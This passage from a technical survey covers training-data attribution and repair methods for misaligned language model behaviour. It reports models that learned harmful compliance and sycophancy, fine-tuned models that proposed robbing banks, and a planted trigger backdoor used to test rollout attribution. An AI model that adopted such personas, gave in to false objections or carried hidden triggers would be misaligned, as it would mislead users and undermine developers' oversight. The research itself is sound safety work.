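The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a large neural network. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would also have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers use methods such as EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices. They also often compute gradients only for the small set of extra weights added by parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

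First-order methods drop the Hessian and compare two gradients directly. This can change how the examples rank when the model has more than one weight, whereas with a single weight the Hessian only divides every score by the same number. Suppose the gradient of the behaviour is $(1, 1)$, and two examples push the weights by $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A first-order method scores them 2 and 1, so the first example ranks higher. If the average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, the influence function scores them 0.2 and 1, so the second ranks higher.

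LESS is a first-order method for choosing fine-tuning data. It trains a small set of added weights on a sample of the data and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes a gradient for every training example, rescales it as the Adam optimizer would, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection. It then measures how closely each gradient matches the gradients for examples of the target behaviour, and averages the results over the checkpoints.

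### Comparing activations instead of gradients

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) presents a method that does not use gradients. Xiao and Aranguri designed it for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one.

They represent each training pair $d$ by the difference between the activations for its two responses, and the unwanted behaviour by a similar difference:

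$$v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-}), \qquad v_b = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

In these formulas $\bar a(p, r)$ is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $r$ to prompt $p$. The accepted and rejected responses are $r_d^{+}$ and $r_d^{-}$. The model's reply to a test prompt was $r_0$ before DPO and $r_1$, the unwanted one, afterwards. All the activations come from the model as it was before DPO. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

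$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert\, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

If $v_b = (3, 4)$, a pair with $v_d = (8, 6)$ scores $48 / (5 \times 10) = 0.96$, and a pair with $v_d = (-4, 3)$ scores 0. A pair with $v_d = (0.3, 0.4)$ scores 1, although its two responses barely differ, because the score compares only the directions of $v_d$ and the behaviour vector $v_b$ and ignores their lengths.

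The method assumes that a behaviour corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. If so, the model should have learned the behaviour from training pairs that point in the same direction. Computing the scores requires running the text through the model, but doesn't require gradients or a theory of how the model produces the behaviour.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested this on OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, AllenAI, publishes the training data and intermediate versions. To find the failure, they randomly chose a few hundred real user prompts and a few hundred training pairs, computed the same score for every combination, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. One group showed that DPO had taught the model to use bold headings, and another that it had taught the model to answer "hello" at greater length. A third contained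 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and obeyed afterwards. The method didn't require anyone to specify the failure in advance, but a person still had to recognise what each group had in common.

The requests in that third group often included a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model almost never complied with such requests. After DPO, it gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time across 120 test prompts with 100 responses each. It still refused the same requests without the extra instruction, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the failure. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 complied about 25% of the time.

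The DPO dataset contains 378,341 pairs. AllenAI collected responses from 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them. It used the best response as the accepted one and a random other response as the rejected one. Some pairs therefore trained the model towards the wrong behaviour. In one, a user asked for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi. The accepted response supplied one, and the rejected response was a refusal.

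Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs in three ways. The activation ranking used the average of the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts. The gradient ranking used LESS, adapted to DPO, with the same 150 prompts. For the text ranking, a language model rated the toxicity of each response, and each pair's score was the accepted response's toxicity minus the rejected response's. For each ranking, they removed the top pairs and reran DPO in full. The table shows the rate of harmful responses after retraining.

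| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |
| Text, read by a judge model | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | none |

The best method depends on how much data the developer is willing to discard. The activation ranking did best of the three when Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the dataset, and worst when they removed 3,000. Removing the judge's top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the dataset, gave most of the improvement that the activation ranking gave with 30,000. A second judge, which looked for toxic responses that also followed the user's instructions closely, did slightly better than the first with 3,000 pairs removed, at 3.17%.

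The judge's ranking stopped helping after the first 3,000 pairs, presumably because it had already found the blatant cases. The gradient ranking got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure how sensitive the model is to individual examples, which becomes a noisy guide further down the list. The later removals may instead have included pairs that had taught the model to refuse.

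Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study's confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. Results from the random removals ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%, a wider spread than the gap between 2.86% and 3.61%. The study is good evidence that all three rankings found pairs that mattered, but weaker evidence about which ranking was best.

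The costs also exclude the search for the 150 prompts. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without an added instruction, from the model before and after DPO. That would come to 3.2 million responses, which a judge model then had to rate. The activation and gradient rankings both relied on this search, but the toxicity judge didn't. A developer who already has a good set of failing prompts can ignore this expense, but for anyone else $30 is far too low an estimate.

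Most of the highest-ranked pairs consisted of a harmful request, an accepted response that complied and a rejected response that refused. A judge model could search for that pattern, which would be a stronger text baseline than toxicity. But someone would have to think of the pattern first, whereas here the ranking revealed it.

### Swapped labels and discarded source models

In those pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, so Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the two responses instead of removing the pair. Swapping the top 30,000 pairs in the activation ranking cut harmful responses to 1.66%, 78% below the starting rate. Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut them to 4.96%, so nearly half of the improvement required no attribution.

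Swapping that many labels probably weakens much of what DPO teaches, good and bad. In the random control, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 72.5% to 68.5%, and the share of safe requests it wrongly refused rose from 6.8% to 10.8%. Swapping by the activation ranking did similar damage, whereas removing pairs left maths scores about the same and raised wrongful refusals only slightly. The activation ranking also did badly with fewer swaps. With 12,000 swaps it reached 6.33%, worse than the random control's 5.16%, while the gradient ranking reached 2.57%.

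Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction by filtering out whole source models. For each ranking, they found the four models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented in the top 3,000 pairs, and removed every pair that contained a response from any of them. This lowered the rate to 1.17% with a variant of the activation ranking that scores each pair by its best match among the 150 vectors instead of the average. The rate was 2.33% with the basic activation ranking, 3.03% with the toxicity judge and 3.28% with gradients.

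These figures don't compare the rankings fairly, because the four models chosen by the activation ranking had written about 99,000 accepted responses and the four chosen by the judge only about 32,000. A proper control would remove other models that had written the same number of accepted responses. The result is still useful, because it is easier for a developer to stop using a bad source than to inspect 30,000 pairs.

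All of this concerns one behaviour in one family of models. That restriction is hard to avoid because few developers publish everything needed to retrain their models.

### A failure with no culprit examples

The activation method failed in a second test, on the successor model OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user disagree. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. The researchers ranked the training pairs by activation differences and removed up to 60,000 of them, but this barely reduced the rate.

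They had computed the behaviour vector slightly differently, using activations from the model after DPO for its new responses. Xiao and Aranguri had found this version weaker when added to the original OLMo 2 model, where it raised harmful compliance to 19%, compared with 29% for the usual version. A stronger vector might therefore have done somewhat better on sycophancy.

It probably wouldn't have done much better, because no examples in the data were an obvious cause. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them showed the model giving in to a false objection. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the part of the dataset that mattered most produced the full effect, so removing almost any particular group of examples would not eliminate the sycophancy.

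In that part, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every accepted response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of source models, and compared each version's sycophancy with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the sources of the accepted and rejected responses gave in. This one number accounted for 76% of the variation. When they kept the original responses but swapped which model's were accepted, sycophancy fell from 35% to 0.6%.

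Measuring behaviour and retraining gave much stronger evidence about the cause than any ranking of examples would have. The shop would be in a similar position if an unusually generous agent had written most of its old chats. Even if each chat followed the rules, the assistant could learn to be generous from the whole collection, and no ranking of individual chats would reveal why.

### Joining probes to influence functions

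The methods so far treat gradients and activations as rivals. Kowal and colleagues combine them. An ordinary influence function for a language model usually starts from one test answer and looks for training examples that made its exact words more likely. As a result, it can favour examples that share incidental vocabulary with the answer. Concept Influence keeps the formula but changes the behaviour it measures to

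$$\phi(\theta) = v \cdot a(x, \theta)$$

where $a(x, \theta)$ is the activation on a test input and $v$ is a direction for some concept, such as a linear probe or an SAE latent. The score then estimates how much a training example strengthens the concept, whatever words express it.

In one test, a model recommended violent revenge in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Kowal and colleagues used an SAE to summarise the training examples that each method ranked highly. The ordinary influence function's top examples were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Those from Concept Influence, which used a direction for "evil", were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

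They also show how simpler scores follow from the formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix, and ignoring how changes in weights affect different inputs differently, leaves approximately the following:

$$v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

Here $y$ is the response in the training data and $y'$ is the model's own response to the same prompt. The projection difference is close to Xiao and Aranguri's score, but it uses the model's own response in place of the rejected one. A still simpler score, the vector filter, drops the second term and leaves $v \cdot a(x, y)$. For example, let $v$ be $(0.6, 0.8)$, with activations of $(5, 5)$ for the training response and $(4, 5)$ for the model's own response. The vector filter gives 7.0 and the projection difference gives 0.6. The concept is strong in the training example, but the model already writes that way, so training on the example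 would change little.

The approximations save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 with an ordinary influence function, not counting the work of approximating the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57.

Kowal and colleagues compared the four methods on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They mixed good and bad examples in equal numbers, removed those with the highest scores and retrained. With Qwen2.5-7B and a judge that rated how "evil" the answers were, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The scores that took less compute were competitive when the bad examples resembled the resulting behaviour, as with bad medical advice. But when the bad examples were maths solutions containing mistakes,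 the vector filter sometimes failed completely. It searches for text that looks evil, so it can miss mistakes in maths, whereas gradient-based methods can still detect that training on them pushes the model in a bad direction.

On OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations, the vector filter performed best. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest did as well on an instruction-following test as a model trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the full-data model. Both scores are very low, so this mainly shows that the method that needs the least compute can be good enough.

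All four methods use activations or gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a language model reading the examples would have done as well, but it does show that how a method ranks training examples depends on its type. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found the same in a broader comparison of 12 methods on seven models. Rankings from gradients, activations, text embeddings and shared words agreed little, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being faulty. Agreement between two gradient methods is only weak confirmation, so retraining is a better test of a ranking than comparing it with a second one.

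### Which bad advice does the damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by using training sets in which every example was bad. After they trained a version of OLMo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers to questions on other subjects were misaligned. They wanted to know whether some of the advice had contributed more to the misalignment than the rest.

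To compute influence, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions and had a judge model rate them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was from that question's average, so that anything the good and bad answers had in common would cancel out. They trained 12 models for each way of filtering the data, which makes their results less vulnerable to chance than the OLMo 2 results.

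Removing a random 20% of the advice did not change the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Training on only one tenth of the data gave a wider spread, with the most influential tenth about 20 points above a random tenth and the least influential tenth about 20 points below.

Judging examples by their text worked less well here. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% that WildGuard, a published classifier of harmful content, rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly. They also wrote a rubric covering five properties (wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence) and had a language model score each example on it. Influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was moderate,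 and choosing data by the rubric changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the influence scores. The 20% of examples that WildGuard rated worst contained more bad advice than the 20% with the highest influence, but removing the high-influence examples reduced misalignment slightly more. Finding bad examples is evidently a different task from finding the most damaging ones. The judge had done well on OLMo 2 partly because the bad examples there were also the most damaging.

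Influence scores could not explain why some examples did more damage. One of the most influential examples advises a paralegal who wants to work in software to get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential sends an experienced analyst to a beginners' Excel class. The first is more absurd, but the rubric was meant to measure properties like absurdity, and it accounted for only part of the difference. Another part may come from how strongly the examples teach the narrow task itself, since models trained on the least influential 20% also gave less bad career advice.

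The rankings also varied between models. Two training runs of the same model gave influence scores with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. Rankings from other models still helped, but usually less than the model's own. Cleaning a dataset once for use with several models will therefore probably give weaker results than cleaning it for each model separately.

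Even with the best ranking, removing a fifth of the data still left a model that was misaligned 40% of the time, because the remaining advice was also bad.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier cause in pretraining data. They identified SAE latents that made models misaligned when steered, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the latents most strongly. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Strong activation is therefore not enough to show that a document causes misalignment. The experiment doesn't rule out the documents as a cause either, since pretraining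 on them may affect a model differently from a short fine-tuning run at the end.

### When the model writes its own training data

OpenAI's sycophancy and goblin problems came from reward signals in reinforcement learning, where it is harder to trace a failure to particular training examples. In online reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, called rollouts, and the rewards they receive. There is no fixed dataset to search, and removing an early rollout can change all the later ones.

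Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether gradients can identify the rollouts responsible for a behaviour. He built a test harness called BehaviorTrace around Qwen2.5-1.5B and planted a behaviour whose cause he knew, which was to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". He introduced the link with ten ordinary training examples, then gave a large bonus to some of the rollouts containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In a closely matched earlier version of the experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had no effect, so the bonus did reinforce the behaviour.

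In two of three training runs, a control that ranked steps only by the size of their gradients, without any information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted gradient method at finding rollouts that had received the bonus. About 9% of all rollouts had received it, compared with around 40% of the top-ranked rollouts under the targeted methods and 39% to 42% under the control.

The training algorithm, GRPO, explains why. It samples several responses to each prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

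$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four responses earn 8, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and the model learns from all four. If all of them earn 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The bonus created differences in reward, which created large gradients. The methods had mostly found the steps in which any learning took place. Among those steps, none did noticeably better than chance at identifying boosted rollouts.

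Tracing was difficult partly because every rollout in a step shared one combined gradient. Nautiyal therefore sampled new responses from a saved version of the model and computed a separate gradient for each. But by then 82% to 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so the model assigned a low probability to any response without it. Ranking responses by the probability the model assigned them gave an AUC of 0.724 in one run, compared with 0.669 for the targeted gradient method.

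After Nautiyal controlled for this, the targeted method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in three runs with identical settings. When he sampled new responses from the model that had scored 0.624, the score fell to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher who ran the experiment only once could have reported either success or failure.

In every run, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone matched a target built from places where the word occurred in real responses, with cosines of 0.11 to 0.30. It did not match a target in which Nautiyal placed the word at the start of an artificial reply. Scoring particular tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, where a few relevant tokens have little effect on the total.

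The experiment used a small model and a nonsense word, and it did not test activation differences, so it doesn't rule out attribution in reinforcement learning. Attribution was also unnecessary for this behaviour, because searching the logs for "QZXBT" and checking which matches had received high rewards would have found nearly all the boosted rollouts. The same kind of search would work for goblins but not for sycophancy, which has no telltale word. For sycophancy, a developer would probably learn more by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different reward signal each time.

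## How much internal detail a repair needs

Filtering the training data reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, even when a judge model selected what to remove based on the text. Repairs that depend on the model's internals take more preparation, so they should remove more of the failure than a simpler repair would, or damage the rest of the model less.

Researchers have tried repairs at several levels of detail on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad data. In the original 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They asked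 a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, and its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

A repair has to stop such answers without making the model incoherent or preventing it from learning what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Emergent misalignment is a convenient test because it is easy to provoke and grade. It is also easy to reverse, and Wang and colleagues warn that the same light treatment may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

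### Repairs through data and prompts

The simplest repair is more fine-tuning on good examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code, this time using secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5%.

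But the repair was less complete in the model trained on health advice, which went on to write insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Good examples from an unrelated subject seem to suppress the broad misbehaviour while leaving more of the narrow habit that caused it. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

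A developer can also try to prevent the failure. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the prompt when the model is in use. In a toy version, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Normal fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the prompt was removed, often in capitals.

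The proposed explanation is that training changes a model more when the model gives the training text a low probability. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, Spanish answers are likely, so there is little pressure on the model to answer in Spanish whatever the prompt. For emergent misalignment, training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset. A prompt of similar form that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

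The shop could add "You promise refunds that the rules forbid" to its old chats before fine-tuning. It would need to know about the refund promises, but perhaps not which chats were responsible. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, half of 12,000 coding examples contained a trigger and insecure code. The researchers added a prompt to every example, describing an assistant that turns malicious when it sees "an unusual token". The prompt protected the model even though it was the same for every example and didn't name the trigger.

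In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found something similar when training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. The strength of the request matters, because in some cases a prompt that drew out too much of a trait left the model with less of it than before training.

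Later methods have not clearly replaced inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. With this change, misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice was 21% instead of 49% on questions like the training data, and 17% instead of 41% on other questions. Inoculation prompting did better on questions like the training data and about equally well on the others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a better result on the dataset of odd tastes from mixing in a model's statements about itself, but the highest dose added 50% more training examples, while inoculation prompting adds none.

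### Repairs with one direction

Instead of steering by a fixed amount, a developer can remove whatever amount of a direction an activation contains. If $u$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

With the shop's direction for forbidden promises, $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(5, 5)$ has a score of 7. Removing the direction gives $(5, 5) - 7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose score is zero.

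Soligo, Turner and colleagues did this in 2025 using the difference between mean misaligned and mean aligned activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing one such direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Models fine-tuned on different bad datasets also had very similar directions, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. This raised hopes that a developer could find the direction once and reuse it for other failures.

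Those models all started from the same released model, so their failures may have been more alike than independent ones would be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) tested the idea on Olmo-3.1-32B after training it on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing one taken from a version trained on insecure code increased it. A developer should therefore compute the direction from the failure they are trying to repair.

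The direction also doesn't describe what training changed, even though it is a good place to block the behaviour. In one of Soligo and colleagues' models, fine-tuning had added only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights that writes along a single direction. That direction was almost perpendicular to the difference of means (cosine 0.04), and removing the difference of means from the adapter's output reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers evidently turn what the adapter writes into the misaligned direction.

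Chen and colleagues (2025) use similar directions, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as "evil". According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a plain-language description of the trait to build one. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to elicit its opposite, and the vector is the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases.

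Subtracting the vector while the model is in use suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventive steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. This follows the same logic as inoculation prompting. Suppose the shop's model needs a score of 8.4 along $u$ to imitate the bad chats, and its activations currently score 3.4. Normal training would change the weights until the score rose by 5. If the shop adds $5u$ during training, the activations already score 8.4, so imitating the chats no longer requires changing the weights in that direction. When the shop stops adding $5u$, the score returns to 3.4.

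### Steering, prompting and extra data compared

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventive steering with repairs that don't read activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with each defence in turn. One defence, a KL penalty, penalises predictions that differ from the original model's. Another adds ordinary helpful conversations to the training data, in this case 5% extra.

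They also tried choosing those conversations more carefully. For each one, they compared its loss $L_{\text{aligned}}$ under the original model with its average loss $L_{\text{misaligned}}$ under models they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents very low losses from dominating the ranking. A conversation with losses of 2.4 and 1.6 scores about 0.5. A misaligned model predicts high-scoring conversations unusually poorly, so training on them should push against misalignment. Many were refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues left out because the refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent.

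The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last column shows how often the model gave the narrow bad answers it had been trained on. A high number is good here because those answers stand in for what a developer wants the model to learn.

| Defence during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Narrow behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
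| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| 5% random helpful data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected helpful data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventive steering removed slightly more misalignment than the selected data did and kept the model more coherent, but the model learned much less of the narrow behaviour. Each figure comes from one training run per dataset, so the difference in misalignment between 0.8% and 1.0% means little, but the difference in learning is large enough to take seriously.

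Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in Tan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.1. It worked better on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but it also suppressed the narrow behaviour in that model. A small model may respond so weakly to a request to be evil that the training data remains surprising.

The methods differed more in reinforcement learning. Training on school maths problems normally raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66% to 91%. Adding a weak evil vector during training left accuracy at 66%, and adding a strong one lowered it to 38%. The inoculation prompt and the extra helpful data preserved the gain. A vector that spoils the model's answers may leave few good ones to reward. The lost gain is a serious drawback because OpenAI's sycophancy and goblin problems both came from reinforcement learning.

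None of these defences needs much processing. Computing a persona vector took less than an hour on a GPU, and inoculation prompting added almost no work. Selecting the helpful data required scoring every candidate with several models, but a developer could reuse the selection. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected data is the best defence overall. This defence uses the probabilities that models assign to text, not their activations.

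### What latents add to a repair

A difference of means gives one direction for all misaligned behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might separate that behaviour into parts, so a developer could remove only the part that matters. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o and compared the latents' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with the 1,000 most promising latents and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

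The strongest latent, called the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several of the others concerned sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona latent made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues found similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought the rate in misaligned models almost back to normal.

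The latents were more informative than a single direction labelled "misaligned". They separated some behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not make more factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. The latents also suggested that the model had learned to imitate various unpleasant characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened some of them.

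It is less clear that the extra detail improved the repair. Wang and colleagues write that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler activation-based methods. Their account is useful because they tried both, but it concerns the speed of their research, not how much misalignment each method removed. Kaczér and colleagues put the reduction from steering with OpenAI's latents at around 85%, compared with about 95% for their own persona vectors. These two figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show whether the extra detail helped either.

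The latents whose activity changes most in OpenAI's procedure may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, and the procedure requires a good and a bad version of the same model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addressed both problems by estimating how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. The ideal test would remove one latent at a time and measure how much less likely the answer became, but this would take far too long with about two million latents.

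They approximate the result with the first term of a Taylor expansion, which assumes that the effect of a small change continues in a straight line. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to $a_t$. The latent's attribution is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

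The first bracket measures how the loss responds as the activation moves along the latent's direction, and the second measures how far the activation is above its average in that direction. Suppose the activation is 3 above average and the gradient for a bad answer is $-0.2$, so more of the latent makes that answer more likely. The attribution is $-(-0.2) \times 3 = 0.6$, meaning that removing the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6. If the gradient for a good answer to the same prompt is 0.1, the attribution for that answer is $-0.3$. The difference, 0.9, measures how much the latent raises the likelihood of the bad answer relative to the good one. The approximation is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the actual activation and the average.

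The researchers applied this to a model trained on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences and kept the top 100 latents. Compared with the top 100 chosen by change in activity, more of these latents could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

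In a second case, a model sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The top latent across 148 pairs of answers was the same as in the first case. It was most active on angry political argument, and the researchers called it the "provocative" latent. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second, more than any other latent they tried. This connection would be hard to guess from the two behaviours, so it is a good example of what an SAE can reveal.

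However, the study is incomplete as a comparison of repair methods. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared attribution with another way of choosing latents, and showed the typical effect of random ones. They could also have used the 35 pairs to compute a difference of means, which would have taken almost no compute and shown whether the latent was a better direction to steer with. This baseline seems particularly important because SAEs had already done worse than linear probes at detecting known properties.

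Other researchers use latents during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its task without them. The directions can come from an SAE or from simpler methods. Preventive steering, by contrast, supplies the unwanted trait so that the model doesn't need to learn it.

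A developer using concept ablation has to know which directions to remove. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes one way to choose latents for a similar defence. It lets a model become misaligned, compares the latents' activity on 44 prompts before and after, and then tries to separate latents that cause the misbehaviour from those that merely accompany it. Even its smallest SAEs have more than 60,000 latents, so testing each one directly would be slow. The method takes much more preparation than writing an inoculation prompt, and only a comparison on the same model could show whether the extra work is worthwhile.

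### Finding the responsible components

An older result about facts suggests that the parts of a network that produce a behaviour are not necessarily the ones to change to repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to find where the language model GPT-J stored 652 facts. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The activations that recover the most probability carry the most information about the fact.

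They also edited the weights of one layer at a time to make GPT-J give a false answer. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers it identified. At layer 6, the usual choice for this kind of edit, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was $-0.13$, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

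These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. Average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that also means a developer could have chosen almost any layer without tracing. The researchers also designed a type of edit that closely matched the tracing procedure. Tracing predicted success for that edit, but always choosing the same early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. An edit can apparently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it.

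Behaviours may differ from facts, and newer research has tested components directly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, another on risky financial advice and a third on dangerous extreme-sports advice. They then looked for the attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, that were responsible for the misalignment.

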